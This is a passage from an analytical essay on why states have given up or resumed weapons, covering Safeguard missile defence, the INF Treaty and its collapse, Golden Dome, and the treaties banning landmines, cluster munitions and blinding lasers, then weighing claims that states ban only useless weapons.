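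Officials knew about Safeguard's weakness before the treaty. Spinardi found that Bell Laboratories, the main contractor, warned the administration in April 1970 that the system would meet its specifications but contribute very little. In January 1971 Kissinger complained that the government was "justifying a missile defense which won't work". A bigger system might not have worked much better. The Pentagon estimated that with all four Minuteman sites, 200 to 300 missiles would survive an attack by 1,000 to 1,400 warheads, but that 2,000 warheads would overwhelm the defence.

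The treaty also did little to shrink each site. The 384 interceptors planned for the four Minuteman fields come to 96 per site, slightly below the limit of 100. Until 1972, supporters' best argument for a weak first site was that it would be the start of a larger system. The treaty ended that argument by ruling out the other sites.

The cap also gave neither side much reason to cheat. A site with 120 interceptors is nearly as useless as one with 100, so a small violation would have gained almost nothing. A violation big enough to matter would have required hundreds of interceptors and several new radars, which satellites would have seen.

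Safeguard may still have been useful in the negotiations. Bowen writes that its rapid construction is generally thought to have helped persuade the Soviet Union to sign. Nixon later said he had wanted it as a bargaining chip. Spinardi doubts that this was his only reason, partly because the administration's 1969 analysis found that a complete ban would favour the Soviet Union.

### The vote to close it

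The Pentagon had lost interest in Safeguard before it was finished. According to Lang (2017) in *SMDC History*, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger told the Army in 1973 to plan for reduced operations, and the following February he told Congress that the site would run at full capacity for only a year.

Lang dates the Safeguard site's full operation to 28 September 1975. The U.S. Army Center of Military History's *Department of the Army Historical Summary, FY 1976* (1977) gives 1 October. The House voted to shut the site down on 2 October, after Pentagon witnesses confirmed that a Soviet attack could overwhelm it, and the Senate agreed in November. The spending law restricted the site's operating money to closing it (Voteview, *94th Congress > Senate > Vote 610*). Safeguard's mission ended on 10 February 1976.

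The Ronald Reagan Minuteman Missile State Historic Site's *The End of Safeguard* (2024) says the site had been able to mount a limited defence since April 1975, and calls the common claim that Safeguard worked for a single day a myth. The Army had spent $5.9 billion on the system. If it could have saved 20 Minutemen, that would be about $300 million per missile, compared with roughly $7 million for a new Minuteman III. The 1974 protocol, which confirmed the American right to keep the site, took effect in May 1976, three months after the site had closed.

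Safeguard was therefore obsolete, and the treaty ruled out the expansion that might have changed this. The Soviet Union was under the same limit but kept its interceptors around Moscow, and Russia still operates their successors. A hundred interceptors were of little use against the American arsenal, but they mattered to a country with few warheads. Britain spent about £1 billion on Chevaline, an upgrade to its submarine missiles, largely to get them past the Moscow defences.

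### Why both sides gave up intermediate-range missiles

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres (about 300 to 3,400 miles), whether they carried nuclear or conventional warheads. It did not cover missiles on ships or aircraft.

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three nuclear warheads that could reach all of western Europe. NATO responded in 1979 with what the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* calls a dual-track decision, agreeing to accept new American missiles in Europe and to support talks to limit such missiles on both sides. The first American missiles arrived in late 1983. They included the Pershing II, which could hit targets in the western Soviet Union in about ten minutes.

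The Soviet Union had to destroy 1,846 missiles and the United States only 846, but the Soviet Union had more to gain from removing the other side's missiles. The SS-20 could not reach Washington, while the Pershing II threatened Soviet territory and left Soviet leaders very little time to react. Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, also wanted better relations with the West and lower military spending. In February 1987 he dropped his demand that an agreement on these missiles also limit American research on missile defence.

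President Reagan had proposed eliminating the missiles in 1981, when the Soviet Union had hundreds of them and the United States had not yet deployed its own. The United States had little to give up then, but by 1987 accepting the proposal meant scrapping new weapons. General Bernard Rogers, NATO's military commander, publicly objected to losing them. West European governments, however, were under pressure to remove the American missiles because millions of people had marched against them.

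Both countries could also still hit the same targets with bombers, submarines and intercontinental missiles. In the earlier two-state game, this would make a missile's value (V) only slightly higher than its cost (C), while the harm from a rival's missile (L) was large. If V is 4, C is 3 and L is 12, the threshold from the two-period example, 2(V − C)/L, is 1/6. A state then has reason to comply as long as its chance of being caught and answered is higher than that. These numbers are made up, but they illustrate a possible reason this weapon was easier to give up than most weapons that states want.

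The talks at first dealt only with missiles in Europe. NTI's *Treaty on the Elimination of Their Intermediate-Range and Shorter-Range Missiles* explains that the negotiators later extended the ban to the whole world and added shorter-range missiles. A worldwide ban was easier to check because the Soviet Union could have moved SS-20s from Asia to Europe in a crisis. Inspectors also did not have to count missiles, since a single banned missile anywhere would be a violation.

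### Inspectors at the factory gate

The treaty provided for five kinds of on-site inspection:

- Baseline inspections checked each side's declaration of how many missiles it had and where.
- Elimination inspections let each side watch the other destroy its missiles.
- Close-out inspections confirmed that a base had stopped handling them.
- Quota inspections were visits at short notice to listed sites. Once the inspectors had named a site, the host had nine hours to get them there.
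- Continuous monitoring kept inspectors at the gates of one factory in each country, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah.

The Votkinsk plant needed permanent monitoring because it still made the SS-25, an intercontinental missile whose first stage looked much like that of the SS-20. American inspectors could measure what left the plant and X-ray the canisters.

The two countries burned missiles, blew them up or cut them apart, and the Soviet Union destroyed 72 of its SS-20s by launching them. The treaty let both countries remove the nuclear warheads first and keep them. The Soviet Union had to eliminate more than 900 shorter-range missiles in the first 18 months, and FAS says American inspectors observed every elimination at the Soviet sites. In all, American teams made 452 visits and escorted 270 foreign teams, according to an FAS account of the inspection agency's work.

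*Twenty-five Years of the INF Treaty*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, quotes the State Department as calling these arrangements "the most detailed and stringent in the history of nuclear arms control". They worked very well for the missiles both sides had declared, but were less suited to finding a new one, because inspectors could visit only listed sites, and only until 2001.

### The dispute over the 9M729

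In July 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile with a banned range, and it repeated the charge every year through 2018, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*. The United States later identified the missile as the 9M729, which Russia said could fly only 480 kilometres, just under the limit.

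The treaty let a country test missiles meant for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land. In November 2018 Dan Coats, the American director of national intelligence, said that Russia had fired the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to well beyond 500 kilometres, and then from a mobile launcher to less than 500. Either test might have been legal by itself, but by his account the two together gave Russia a mobile missile that it knew could fly a banned distance.

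In January 2019 Russia invited foreign military attachés to look at a 9M729 canister. This did not settle the dispute over the missile's range, because nobody can tell how far a missile will fly by looking at its container, just as nobody could tell from the quay that the Italian cruiser Gorizia was too heavy. Russia also complained that launchers at an American missile defence site in Romania were of a type that could fire Tomahawk cruise missiles. The United States replied that the site lacked the equipment and software to do so.

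The American charge was better supported. NATO's members endorsed it in December 2018, and later evidence has strengthened it. In October 2025 Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, confirmed to Reuters that Russia had used the 9M729 against Ukraine. An unnamed Ukrainian official counted 23 launches since August, and a military source told Reuters that one of the missiles had flown more than 1,200 kilometres. If that distance is right, Russia's stated range of 480 kilometres was false.

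The case is also relevant to Iklé's question about what happens after a violation is detected. For several years the United States tried diplomacy, penalised two Russian companies and began research on a missile of its own, but Russia kept the 9M729. The remaining response was to withdraw, which also released Russia from the treaty. The United States gave six months' notice in February 2019, and the treaty ended on 2 August.

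### China outside the treaty

China never joined the treaty and built a large force of the missiles that the treaty banned. In 2017 Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, told Congress that about 95% of China's missile force would violate the treaty if China were a member. The Pentagon's 2024 report on the Chinese military estimated that China had about 1,300 medium-range and 500 intermediate-range ballistic missiles, which together are nearly as many as the Soviet Union destroyed.

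The United States and Russia invited other countries to join the ban in 2007, but none did. China has consistently refused, saying that the two countries with by far the largest nuclear arsenals should cut those first. It also had a good military reason to refuse. Most of its likely targets, such as American bases in Japan and Guam, are within intermediate range, and the United States could still attack China from ships and aircraft, which the treaty did not limit.

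When President Trump announced in October 2018 that he meant to leave the INF Treaty, he mentioned both Russia's violation and China's freedom to build the missiles it banned. China's missiles had made the treaty less valuable to the United States because they threatened American forces whether or not Russia complied. Russia's violation probably gave the United States an immediate reason to leave and removed the main argument for staying.

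### What both sides have deployed since 2019

The United States tested a ground-launched Tomahawk on 18 August 2019, 16 days after the treaty ended. The missile flew more than 500 kilometres. Its launcher was from the same family as those in Romania that Russia had complained about, though the test does not prove that the Romanian launchers could have fired a Tomahawk.

Deployment took longer. In April 2024 the Army sent Typhon, a truck-mounted launcher for Tomahawks and another missile, to the Philippines, and in September 2025 it took one to Japan for an exercise. In July 2024 the United States and Germany announced plans to station American long-range missiles in Germany from 2026.

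Russia had said in 2019 that it would not deploy such missiles unless the United States did so first, a promise that was hard to believe because Russia already had the 9M729. In November 2024 it fired a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. It formally dropped the promise in August 2025, blaming American deployments, and that December it announced that Oreshnik was in service in Belarus.

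European countries are now buying missiles as well. Germany plans to spend €12 billion on its own cruise and hypersonic missiles, according to Militarnyi's *Germany Invests €12 Billion in Its Own Cruise and Hypersonic Missiles* (2026), which cites a Politico report on internal defence ministry documents. NATO intends to strike bases, depots and arms factories inside Russia if Russia attacks, but most of the new European missiles are not due until 2027 or later (YAC News, *NATO plans deep strikes on Russian bases and factories if attacked*, 2026).

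*Europäische Deep-Strike-Fähigkeiten und die Frage der nuklearen Eskalation* (hartpunkt, 2026) reports that French officials worry Germany's new missiles could escalate a war with Russia. Unlike the Pershing II, these missiles will carry conventional warheads, but a Russian commander who saw one coming might not know its target or whether a nuclear attack would follow.

### How missile defence came back

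The United States also had to leave a treaty before it could build a national missile defence. President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal from the ABM Treaty in December 2001, and it took effect the following June. The two reversals still differed, because the ABM Treaty had allowed the United States a site with 100 interceptors all along, and the country left that right unused for 26 years after it closed Safeguard. It left no comparable allowance unused under the INF Treaty, and its quick test in 2019 suggests that the INF Treaty had been holding it back.

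In 1983 Reagan revived the idea of missile defence with a research programme into lasers, space-based weapons, and interceptors that would destroy a warhead by hitting it, without a nuclear explosion. The interceptors eventually worked well enough to deploy, and the first of the new system went into silos in Alaska in 2004. But Spinardi argues that missile defence came to seem more effective mainly because the threat had changed. After the Soviet Union collapsed, American planners worried more about countries such as North Korea, which might have a few simple missiles.

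Golden Dome, which President Trump ordered in January 2025, returns to the harder problem of protecting the whole country from Russian and Chinese missiles as well. It would do this partly with interceptors in orbit, which the ABM Treaty would have banned. Trump first put the cost at $175 billion, and the Pentagon now puts it at $185 billion. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in May 2026 that it could cost up to $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Bureaucracy Times' *The Pentagon Says Golden Dome Costs $185 Billion* (2026) cautions that the Pentagon's figure and the budget office's are not directly comparable, because the budget office priced a model of such a system.

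Analysts quoted in *Golden Dome costs driven by interceptors, not launch, analysts say* (Albon, 2025) say the number of interceptors matters more to the cost than the price of launching them. The fall in launch prices since Reagan's time therefore helps less than one might expect. An interceptor in low orbit is within reach of any given launch site for only a few minutes at a time, so most of the fleet is out of range at any moment. An American Physical Society panel estimated that stopping one modern solid-fuel missile this way could take at least 1,600 interceptors in orbit.

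*There's Not Enough Money in the World for Trump's Golden Dome* (Wilkins, 2026) multiplies that figure by the roughly 750 intercontinental missiles that Russia and China may have, and gets 1.2 million interceptors. This is too high, because interceptors out of reach of one missile field may be within reach of another. The multiplication works for missiles launched together from the same place. The largest fleet in a study by the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, had 85,400 space interceptors and might cost $6 trillion. By the physicists' ratio, it could stop about 53 intercontinental missiles launched at once from one area. That might be enough against North Korea, but Russia or China could overwhelm it by adding missiles, which would cost them far less than the extra interceptors would cost the United States.

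Supporters can reply that even an imperfect defence would make an attacker less sure of success, and that Golden Dome also includes ground-based interceptors, which avoid the problem of being in the wrong part of an orbit. But Russia already cites American missile defence as its reason for building Burevestnik, so a partial defence may still provoke the response that the ABM Treaty was meant to prevent. *Senators question Golden Dome feasibility* (Novelly, 2026) reported in October that leading senators questioned the plan's effectiveness and cost, and that it still lacked the support it needed from lawmakers.

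## Treaty bans on landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers

The INF Treaty bound two rivals that each wanted the other to disarm, whereas countries joined the treaties against anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions whether or not their likely enemies did. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither of the two, but all three accepted a ban on blinding lasers, which hardly any army had acquired.

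| | Anti-personnel mines | Cluster munitions | Blinding lasers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 1997 | 2008 | 1995 |
| In force | 1999 | 2010 | 1998 |
| Forbids | Use, production, stockpiling and transfer | Use, production, stockpiling and transfer | Use and transfer |
| Members | 162 | about 110 | over 100 |
| United States, Russia, China | None joined | None joined | All joined |

### Negotiating without the reluctant

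An anti-personnel mine explodes when someone steps on it or trips a wire, whether that person is a soldier or a farmer, and it may still work decades after a war. Armies used these mines heavily in the Second World War, but governments took half a century to ban them. Project Ploughshares' *Regulating new tools of warfare* recounts that the Geneva Conventions of 1949 dealt only with who should clear mines. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons of 1980 restricted mines but still allowed them.

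The 1980 convention works by consensus, so any member can block a new rule. Its members tightened the rules on mines in 1996 but could not agree on a ban. Natalie Nunn, a specialist in the laws of war, argues in the Lieber Institute's *How Lessons Learned from the CCW Can Help* (2026) that waiting for consensus there can mean settling for whatever the most reluctant states will accept.

That October the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited every government that wanted a total ban to return to Ottawa in December 1997 and sign a treaty. This set a deadline of 14 months, and governments that did not want a total ban had no veto. Countries had to endorse the aim before they could join the final talks in Oslo, where two-thirds of the participants could outvote the rest. The United States asked for an exception for Korea, a delay of nine years and permission to keep the anti-personnel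 mines it packaged alongside its anti-tank mines. The other countries refused, and 122 countries signed the treaty without the United States.

The Ottawa treaty gives members four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their minefields. It does not cover anti-vehicle mines, or charges that a soldier sets off by remote control. It has no permanent inspectors. A member can leave with six months' notice, but not while it is fighting a war.

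Norway used the same method against cluster munitions, which are shells, rockets or bombs that scatter dozens or hundreds of bomblets. Some fail to explode and lie on the ground like mines. In 2006 Israel scattered up to four million bomblets over southern Lebanon, and the United Nations estimated that as many as a million did not go off. The 1980 convention's members again failed to agree on a ban, so Norway gathered willing governments in February 2007, and they set a deadline of the end of 2008 for a treaty. In May 2008, 107 countries adopted the treaty in Dublin, and signing began in Oslo that December.

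The Oslo treaty exempts munitions with fewer than ten bomblets if each bomblet weighs more than 4 kilograms, seeks out a single target, and can destroy and deactivate itself. Germany and a few other countries already had shells like this for attacking tanks, and they kept them when they gave up their older, less accurate cluster munitions.

### What the members thought they were giving up

Many officers doubted the military value of anti-personnel mines. A 1996 study for the Red Cross examined 26 conflicts and found that the mines had rarely, if ever, been decisive. The same year, 15 retired American commanders, including Norman Schwarzkopf, who had led the coalition in the 1991 Gulf War, told President Clinton that a ban would be militarily responsible. Serving American commanders disagreed because a large North Korean army stands within artillery range of Seoul. Clinton had been an early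 champion of a ban, but the United States stayed out of the treaty, saying it still needed mines in Korea (Abramson, 2026, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*). Russia and China said they needed mines to defend long borders. All three countries accepted the weaker rules of 1996.

Cluster munitions were probably more valuable. Jack Watling and Justin Bronk, analysts at the British defence institute RUSI, cite an American finding from the Vietnam War that gunners fired about 13.6 ordinary shells for each enemy soldier killed, but only 1.7 cluster shells. That is a big difference for an army that expects to fight with massed artillery, but few of the countries that signed the ban in 2008 expected to. The American government called cluster munitions legitimate weapons with clear military utility, and kept them.

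Because Axworthy's method gives no country a veto, willing countries can write a strict treaty quickly, but the countries that most want the weapon will not join.

### Effects on use, production and casualties

By late 2025, 94 members of the Ottawa treaty had destroyed over 55 million mines, according to Landmine Monitor (2025), the annual survey by the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. More than 50 countries once made anti-personnel mines. The survey now lists 12 that might make them, and only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea seem to be actively making or developing them.

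The Mine Ban Treaty may also have influenced countries that never joined. Between its adoption and 2024, the United States made no new anti-personnel mines and, Abramson writes, used them in only one incident, in Afghanistan in 2002. But US forces were mostly fighting insurgents or advancing quickly, and needed few mines for either, so this is weaker evidence of a taboo than it looks.

Recorded casualties fell from about 25 a day in 1999 to fewer than ten a day in 2013. The treaty was not the only cause, since long wars in Angola and elsewhere had also ended. Casualties have since risen, to 6,279 people killed or injured in 2024 and 6,929 in 2025, or 19 a day. Half of the 2025 casualties were in Myanmar and Syria, neither of which has joined the treaty. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports 1,891 in Myanmar and 1,602 in Syria.

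These totals also include casualties of other unexploded weapons and of homemade mines. In 2024, factory-made anti-personnel mines caused 1,540 casualties, three times as many as in 2020, and homemade mines caused 2,077. The treaty also bans homemade mines, but the armed groups that make most of them are not parties to it. UN News (2025) reported that most of the victims are civilians and that children made up 77% of all casualties in Afghanistan in 2024.

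Clearing old mines is slow. Deminers cleared 163 square kilometres in 2025 and destroyed 115,000 anti-personnel mines, according to the demining charity MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026). MAG also says in *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) that the area cleared or declared safe fell that year.

Members of the Oslo treaty have destroyed all the cluster munitions they declared, nearly 1.5 million, and by 2025 monitors had found no member using them. Non-members have continued to use them, including Russia and Ukraine, which have both used them in the war in Ukraine, Russia extensively. Recorded casualties rose from 149 in 2021 to 1,172 in 2022, mostly because of that war.

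In July 2023 the United States began sending Ukraine cluster shells, largely because it was running out of ordinary shells to send. Ordinary shells had been an adequate substitute as long as there were enough of them, so the shortage made cluster shells more valuable.

### Five countries leave the mine treaty

In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the Ottawa treaty, which no country had left before. Finland followed in April. The three Baltic states left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. Lithuania had already left the Oslo treaty in March 2025, and the other four never joined it.

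All five cited the threat from Russia. Yet officers in Finland, Latvia and Estonia had recently said they could manage without mines. Finland's armed forces wrote in 2022 that they did not see anti-personnel mines as a critical capability. Latvia's armed forces reviewed the treaty in January 2024 and advised staying in it. Their commander, Leonīds Kalniņš, said mines were only a small part of a barrier, did little against infantry in armoured vehicles, and would tie up a lot of people in peacetime because minefields have to be watched day and night. In December 2024, three months before the ministers' statement, Estonia's commander told a parliamentary committee there was "currently no need for us to withdraw".

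The governments may have left to show resolve, and leaving as a group may have made the criticism easier to bear. The ministers said they wanted "flexibility and freedom of choice", which explains why they would keep the option open but doesn't show that they needed the weapon. The Finnish prime minister said that his country faced no immediate military threat.

The war in Ukraine provides a better military argument, though. When the United States sent Ukraine anti-personnel mines in November 2024, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin explained that Russian attacks now began with soldiers on foot, ahead of their vehicles. Kalniņš's point about armoured infantry applies less to an army that attacks this way. The Baltic and Polish governments may have learnt something that their officers' earlier advice left out, although the Estonian assessment came after Austin spoke.

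Finland, Lithuania and Poland have said they will make mines again. *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (Euronews, November 2026) reported that Europe was planning for anti-personnel mines again. Lebanon has meanwhile joined the mine ban treaty, as the Marshall Islands and Tonga did in 2025, so the treaty's membership has fallen only from 166 to 162.

### Ukraine and the United States

Russia has laid anti-personnel mines across large parts of Ukraine since 2022. It has also modified commercial quadcopter drones to scatter them, according to Human Rights Watch's *landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025).

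Ukraine is a member of the Ottawa treaty, but it missed its 2010 deadline for destroying the millions of mines it inherited from the Soviet Union, and it never finished destroying them. Landmine Monitor reported growing signs in 2024 and 2025 that Ukraine was using mines, and its 2026 edition found that Ukraine had used them. Ukraine could not legally leave the treaty during a war, so in July 2025 it announced that it was suspending it. That December, the other members replied that the treaty does not allow suspension. They asked Ukraine to keep engaging with them, a mild answer to Iklé's question about what follows detection. Most of them sympathised with Ukraine, and punishing it would have helped Russia.

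American policy on anti-personnel mines has changed with almost every president. Obama limited their use to Korea in 2014, Trump lifted the limit in 2020, and Biden restored it in 2022 before making an exception for Ukraine. On 2 December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth rescinded Biden's policy. His memo removes the geographic limit and lets senior commanders decide where to use "non-persistent" mines, which destroy or deactivate themselves after a set time. These mines are less dangerous to civilians than older types if the mechanism works, but the Ottawa treaty bans them too.

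### Did the bans hold only where nobody expected a land war?

Membership of the Ottawa treaty, which bans anti-personnel landmines, suggests that countries were less willing to give up the weapon when they feared invasion. Countries with a hostile army across a land border mostly stayed out, including both Koreas, India, Pakistan, Israel, Armenia and Azerbaijan. Finland and Poland did not join until 2012, when a Russian invasion seemed remote, and both left after the threat began to seem real.

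For the countries near Russia, the Ottawa treaty was closer to a unilateral renunciation than to treaty restraint. Russia kept its own mines throughout Finland's membership. In the earlier two-state game, if its rival keeps a weapon, a state gives up its own only when the weapon's drawbacks, which can include damage to the state's reputation, outweigh its benefits. Finland also risked little retaliation by leaving, since Russia had promised it nothing in return.

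Greece and Turkey are closer to the usual pattern. They are old rivals with a land border, and they joined the Mine Ban Treaty together in 2003. Turkey has destroyed its stockpile. Greece was supposed to finish destroying its own by March 2008 and still has not, though nobody has accused it of laying new mines.

But the absence of a land war doesn't fully explain why countries stay in the Mine Ban Treaty. Norway has stayed in although it borders Russia, but that border is short and lies in the Arctic. Several members have been fighting wars on their own soil for years. Landmine Monitor recorded new mines in ten member countries in 2024 and 2025, including Colombia, Mali and Nigeria, and attributed them to armed groups, not to the governments. Thailand has accused Cambodia, another member, of laying mines along their disputed border, which Cambodia denies.

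The Ottawa treaty's ban on landmines has mostly held, even in wartime. The exceptions are members that have had to defend a long front against a large army, or think they may have to, which is when mines are most useful. The treaty got rid of tens of millions of mines that might otherwise have ended up in civil wars, but it did not make countries give up mines they believed they needed to survive.

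### A ban on lasers made to blind

By the 1980s armies were using lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and engineers could see that they might also burn the eyes of enemy soldiers. Sweden and Switzerland proposed a ban in 1986, but most governments showed little interest because they thought such weapons were science fiction.

Campaigners against blinding lasers had no victims to point to, so a 1994 Red Cross pamphlet linked the weapons to the men blinded by gas in 1918. They also argued that blindness is an exceptionally cruel injury that doctors cannot repair, and that no country still blinded people as a punishment, although many still executed them. In early 1995 sellers advertised two types of laser that armies could use against people, one of them Chinese, which made it harder to dismiss such weapons as science fiction. Under pressure from Human Rights Watch and others, the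 Pentagon changed its position and cancelled an American laser programme shortly before the negotiators met.

A protocol added to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in October 1995 forbids the use of laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. It defines permanent blindness as irreversible loss of sight to below 20/200 in both eyes. A person at that limit has to stand 20 feet away to see what someone with normal sight sees from 200 feet. The protocol also forbids members to transfer such weapons to anyone.

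The protocol does not forbid making or keeping blinding lasers. It allows lasers that dazzle people temporarily, and it allows blinding as a side effect of other uses, such as aiming a laser at a gunsight while somebody is looking through it. Several countries are now fielding lasers powerful enough to burn through drones. These lasers could also blind a person, but the protocol covers them only if their designers intended blinding as one of their functions.

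No army is known to have used blinding lasers widely since. Nunn therefore treats the protocol as a model, and campaigners cite it in talks on autonomous weapons. In Nunn's account, governments saw a new capability, judged its main effect unacceptable and banned it before its use became normal, while still allowing legitimate uses of lasers.

The law professor Rebecca Crootof argued in a 2015 article for Lawfare that the protocol is a poor precedent because blinding lasers had little military value. Armies had other ways to do the same job, since a soldier with a clear line of sight to an enemy can usually shoot him. The protocol did not restrict the uses of lasers that armies cared about. If she is right, governments gave up very little, and their agreement is almost no evidence of whether they would give up something they wanted.

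Crootof's argument is stronger, but she may go slightly too far. Companies were already offering blinding lasers for sale, and the Pentagon had paid for one of its own, so some people saw a use for them. Without the protocol, a few armies would probably have bought some. The ban most likely prevented a modest amount of harm with little loss of military capability. It was worth doing, but it does not show that governments would give up something they badly wanted.

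### Banning a weapon before anyone has used it

Governments have usually banned weapons only after seeing what they did in war, and Project Ploughshares calls the laser protocol a major exception. An early ban has the advantage that no army has yet built its plans around the weapon. But governments cannot be sure what they are giving up, and campaigners have no injuries to show them. When diplomats discussed banning gas shells in 1899, the American delegate, Alfred Thayer Mahan, objected that nobody could yet prove the shells were inhumane.

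In 1868 Russia persuaded other governments to renounce small explosive bullets, which blew apart inside the body. Nineteen states signed, and the ban has mostly held. It applied only to wars among the signatories, because Britain wanted to avoid restrictions in its empire. In the 1890s Britain introduced the dum-dum bullet, which the ban did not cover because it expanded in the body without exploding. Other governments thought the bullet violated the spirit of the 1868 ban, and they banned expanding bullets in 1899. Britain accepted the new ban in 1907, partly to protect its reputation.

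The 1899 conference also banned dropping bombs from balloons, but only for five years. In 1907 France, Germany and Italy opposed a general renewal because they had made progress with aircraft, and in 1911 an Italian airman dropped the first bombs from an aeroplane. Britain had refused to join the original ban, but in 1907 it supported an extension because it feared that aircraft would threaten its naval supremacy. A government may therefore support an early ban because it expects the weapon to work and thinks its rivals will gain more from it.

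Lena Trabucco, writing for the Hoover Institution, concludes that efforts to ban a technology usually fail once it becomes central to military power. Bombing became central to military power, but explosive bullets never did.

A failed early rule can still be of some use, because later negotiators can build on it. Jurists drafted new rules on air warfare in 1923. Governments never adopted them, but the League of Nations invoked them in the 1930s to condemn the bombing of Spanish and Chinese cities. Governments did not agree on detailed rules for attacks from the air until 1977, which was 78 years after the ban on bombing from balloons and long after the air raids of the Second World War.

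## What the weapons cases have in common and where they differ

States gave up these weapons for different reasons, but in ten of the eleven cases below, something else could already do at least part of the weapon's job. The entries are rough judgements, and states gave up several of the weapons for more than one reason.

| Weapon | Main cause of abandonment | What took over its job | Part played by agreement | Verification | Reversal |
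|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships | Treaty restraint until 1936, later obsolescence | Aircraft | Large until 1936, then none | Spies and open observation | Building resumed in 1937; American plan of 2025 for ships of the same name |
| Lethal gas in battle | Low added value against masks; fear of retaliation | Explosives | Moderate | None, but attacks are hard to hide | Later use by Iraq, Syria and others |
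| American chemical stockpile | Obsolescence of the old weapons; treaty restraint for the new ones | Explosives and nuclear weapons | Small for the old weapons, larger for the new | Inspectors | None |
| American biological weapons | Obsolescence | Nuclear weapons | None at first | None | None, but the Soviet Union expanded its own programme |
| Nuclear-powered cruise missile | Obsolescence | Ballistic missiles | None | None | Russian revival |
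| Battlefield nuclear weapons | End of the Cold War; fear of losing warheads | Precise conventional weapons, less so for Russia | Matching pledges | None | Russian missiles in Belarus; new American weapons planned |
| Safeguard missile defence | Obsolescence | Nothing | Ruled out expansion | Satellites | New American defence from 2004 |
| Intermediate-range missiles | Treaty restraint | Submarines, bombers and longer-range missiles, in part | Decisive | Inspectors and satellites | Russian cheating, then both sides after 2019 |
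| Anti-personnel mines | Harm to civilians; modest value to most members | Artillery and other barriers, in part | Large | Members' own reports | Five members left in 2025–26 |
| Cluster munitions | Harm to civilians; modest value to most members | Ordinary shells | Large | Members' own reports | Lithuania left in 2025 |
| Blinding lasers | Low added value | Ordinary weapons | Small | None | None known |

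Eight of the eleven cases were later reversed in some way. Obsolete weapons took longer to return than weapons banned by treaty, as the two-state game predicts. Russia announced its nuclear-powered cruise missile 54 years after the United States cancelled Pluto, and the United States put new interceptors in silos 28 years after it closed Safeguard. Both governments first needed a new reason to want the weapon. But the United States waited only 16 days after the INF Treaty ended to test a missile of the kind the treaty had banned.

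The last column may also omit some cheating, since governments hide it. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2023) notes that the State Department has repeatedly raised concerns about Russia's compliance with the biological and chemical weapons conventions.

### Do states ban only useless weapons?

Devereaux ends his essay on gas by claiming that "the only way you ban weapons is after they are basically useless anyway." He points out that the United States, Russia and China stayed out of the treaties on mines and cluster munitions but joined the convention on chemical weapons. If conscience had guided them, he reasons, they would have given up all three weapons. He also thinks the mine treaty is easy to sign for countries that do not expect to fight a conventional war soon or that can rely on an ally's weapons. Five countries near Russia have left the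 mine treaty since he wrote, which fits his claim well.

Intermediate-range missiles do not fit the idea that banned weapons were already useless. If a weapon was useless, its owners should not return to it when the ban ends, but Russia and the United States both went back to these missiles. Similarly, the navies that could afford battleships ordered them as soon as the naval limits of 1922 lapsed.

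Devereaux could answer that he meant bans on moral grounds. Neither agreement was a moral ban, since governments wanted to save money in 1922 and to remove a military threat in 1987. His narrower claim, that moral objections alone will not make a state give up a weapon it expects to need, holds up well in these cases. The broad claim is wrong, because rivals can also trade away useful weapons.

Such a trade is probably easiest when the sides lose little by giving up the weapon together. The superpowers had other ways to hit the same targets, and navies needed battleships mainly to fight other battleships.

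Scharre and Lamberth agree that most successful bans cover weapons that are not very effective, but they call it "oversimplified" to say that no weapon with military value can be banned. Expanding bullets, for example, stop a person more reliably than ordinary bullets and are less likely to pass through and hit a bystander. Police forces use them widely for these reasons, but armies have mostly kept to the ban of 1899. Armies give up less than this suggests, though, because expanding bullets do worse against body armour.

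The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank that cites the strategist Colin Gray, ridicules the idea that hostile states will limit capabilities "they deem critical to their political goals". This claim is hard to test, because a sceptic can always say that a capability was not critical if a state gave it up. A state's spending on a weapon before the agreement and its actions afterwards are better evidence of how much it valued the weapon. By both measures, the Soviet Union valued the missiles it destroyed.

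### Overlooked restraint or unpromising technology?

Maas argues that people have held back from promising technologies much more often than we realise. His examples include nuclear-powered aircraft, radiological "death dust", and the physicist Edward Teller's proposal for a 10-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. He also counts most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that countries have started or considered. He thinks we overlook such cases because weapons that nobody built are much less memorable than dangerous new ones.

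Some of Maas's examples are weak. One is Project West Ford, an American plan to put half a billion copper needles into orbit to reflect radio signals. The United States launched the needles in 1963 and they worked, but communications satellites did the job better. Another is Teller's bomb, which would have been far too big for any sensible target. Maas also lists delays in which nobody decided to hold back. The flying shuttle appeared only in 1733, after five thousand years of weaving, apparently because nobody had thought of it earlier. He says electric cars declined in the early twentieth century because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine and wanted to go touring, but the limits of early batteries are a more obvious explanation.

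The nuclear programmes are his best evidence. Nuclear weapons clearly work, yet only nine countries have them today, between 24% and 29% of those that started or considered a programme. Some of the others had less need of their own weapons because a nuclear-armed ally protected them, and the United States pressed several to stop. Even so, these governments gave up a weapon that would have worked, so their decisions can't be explained by the technology being unpromising.

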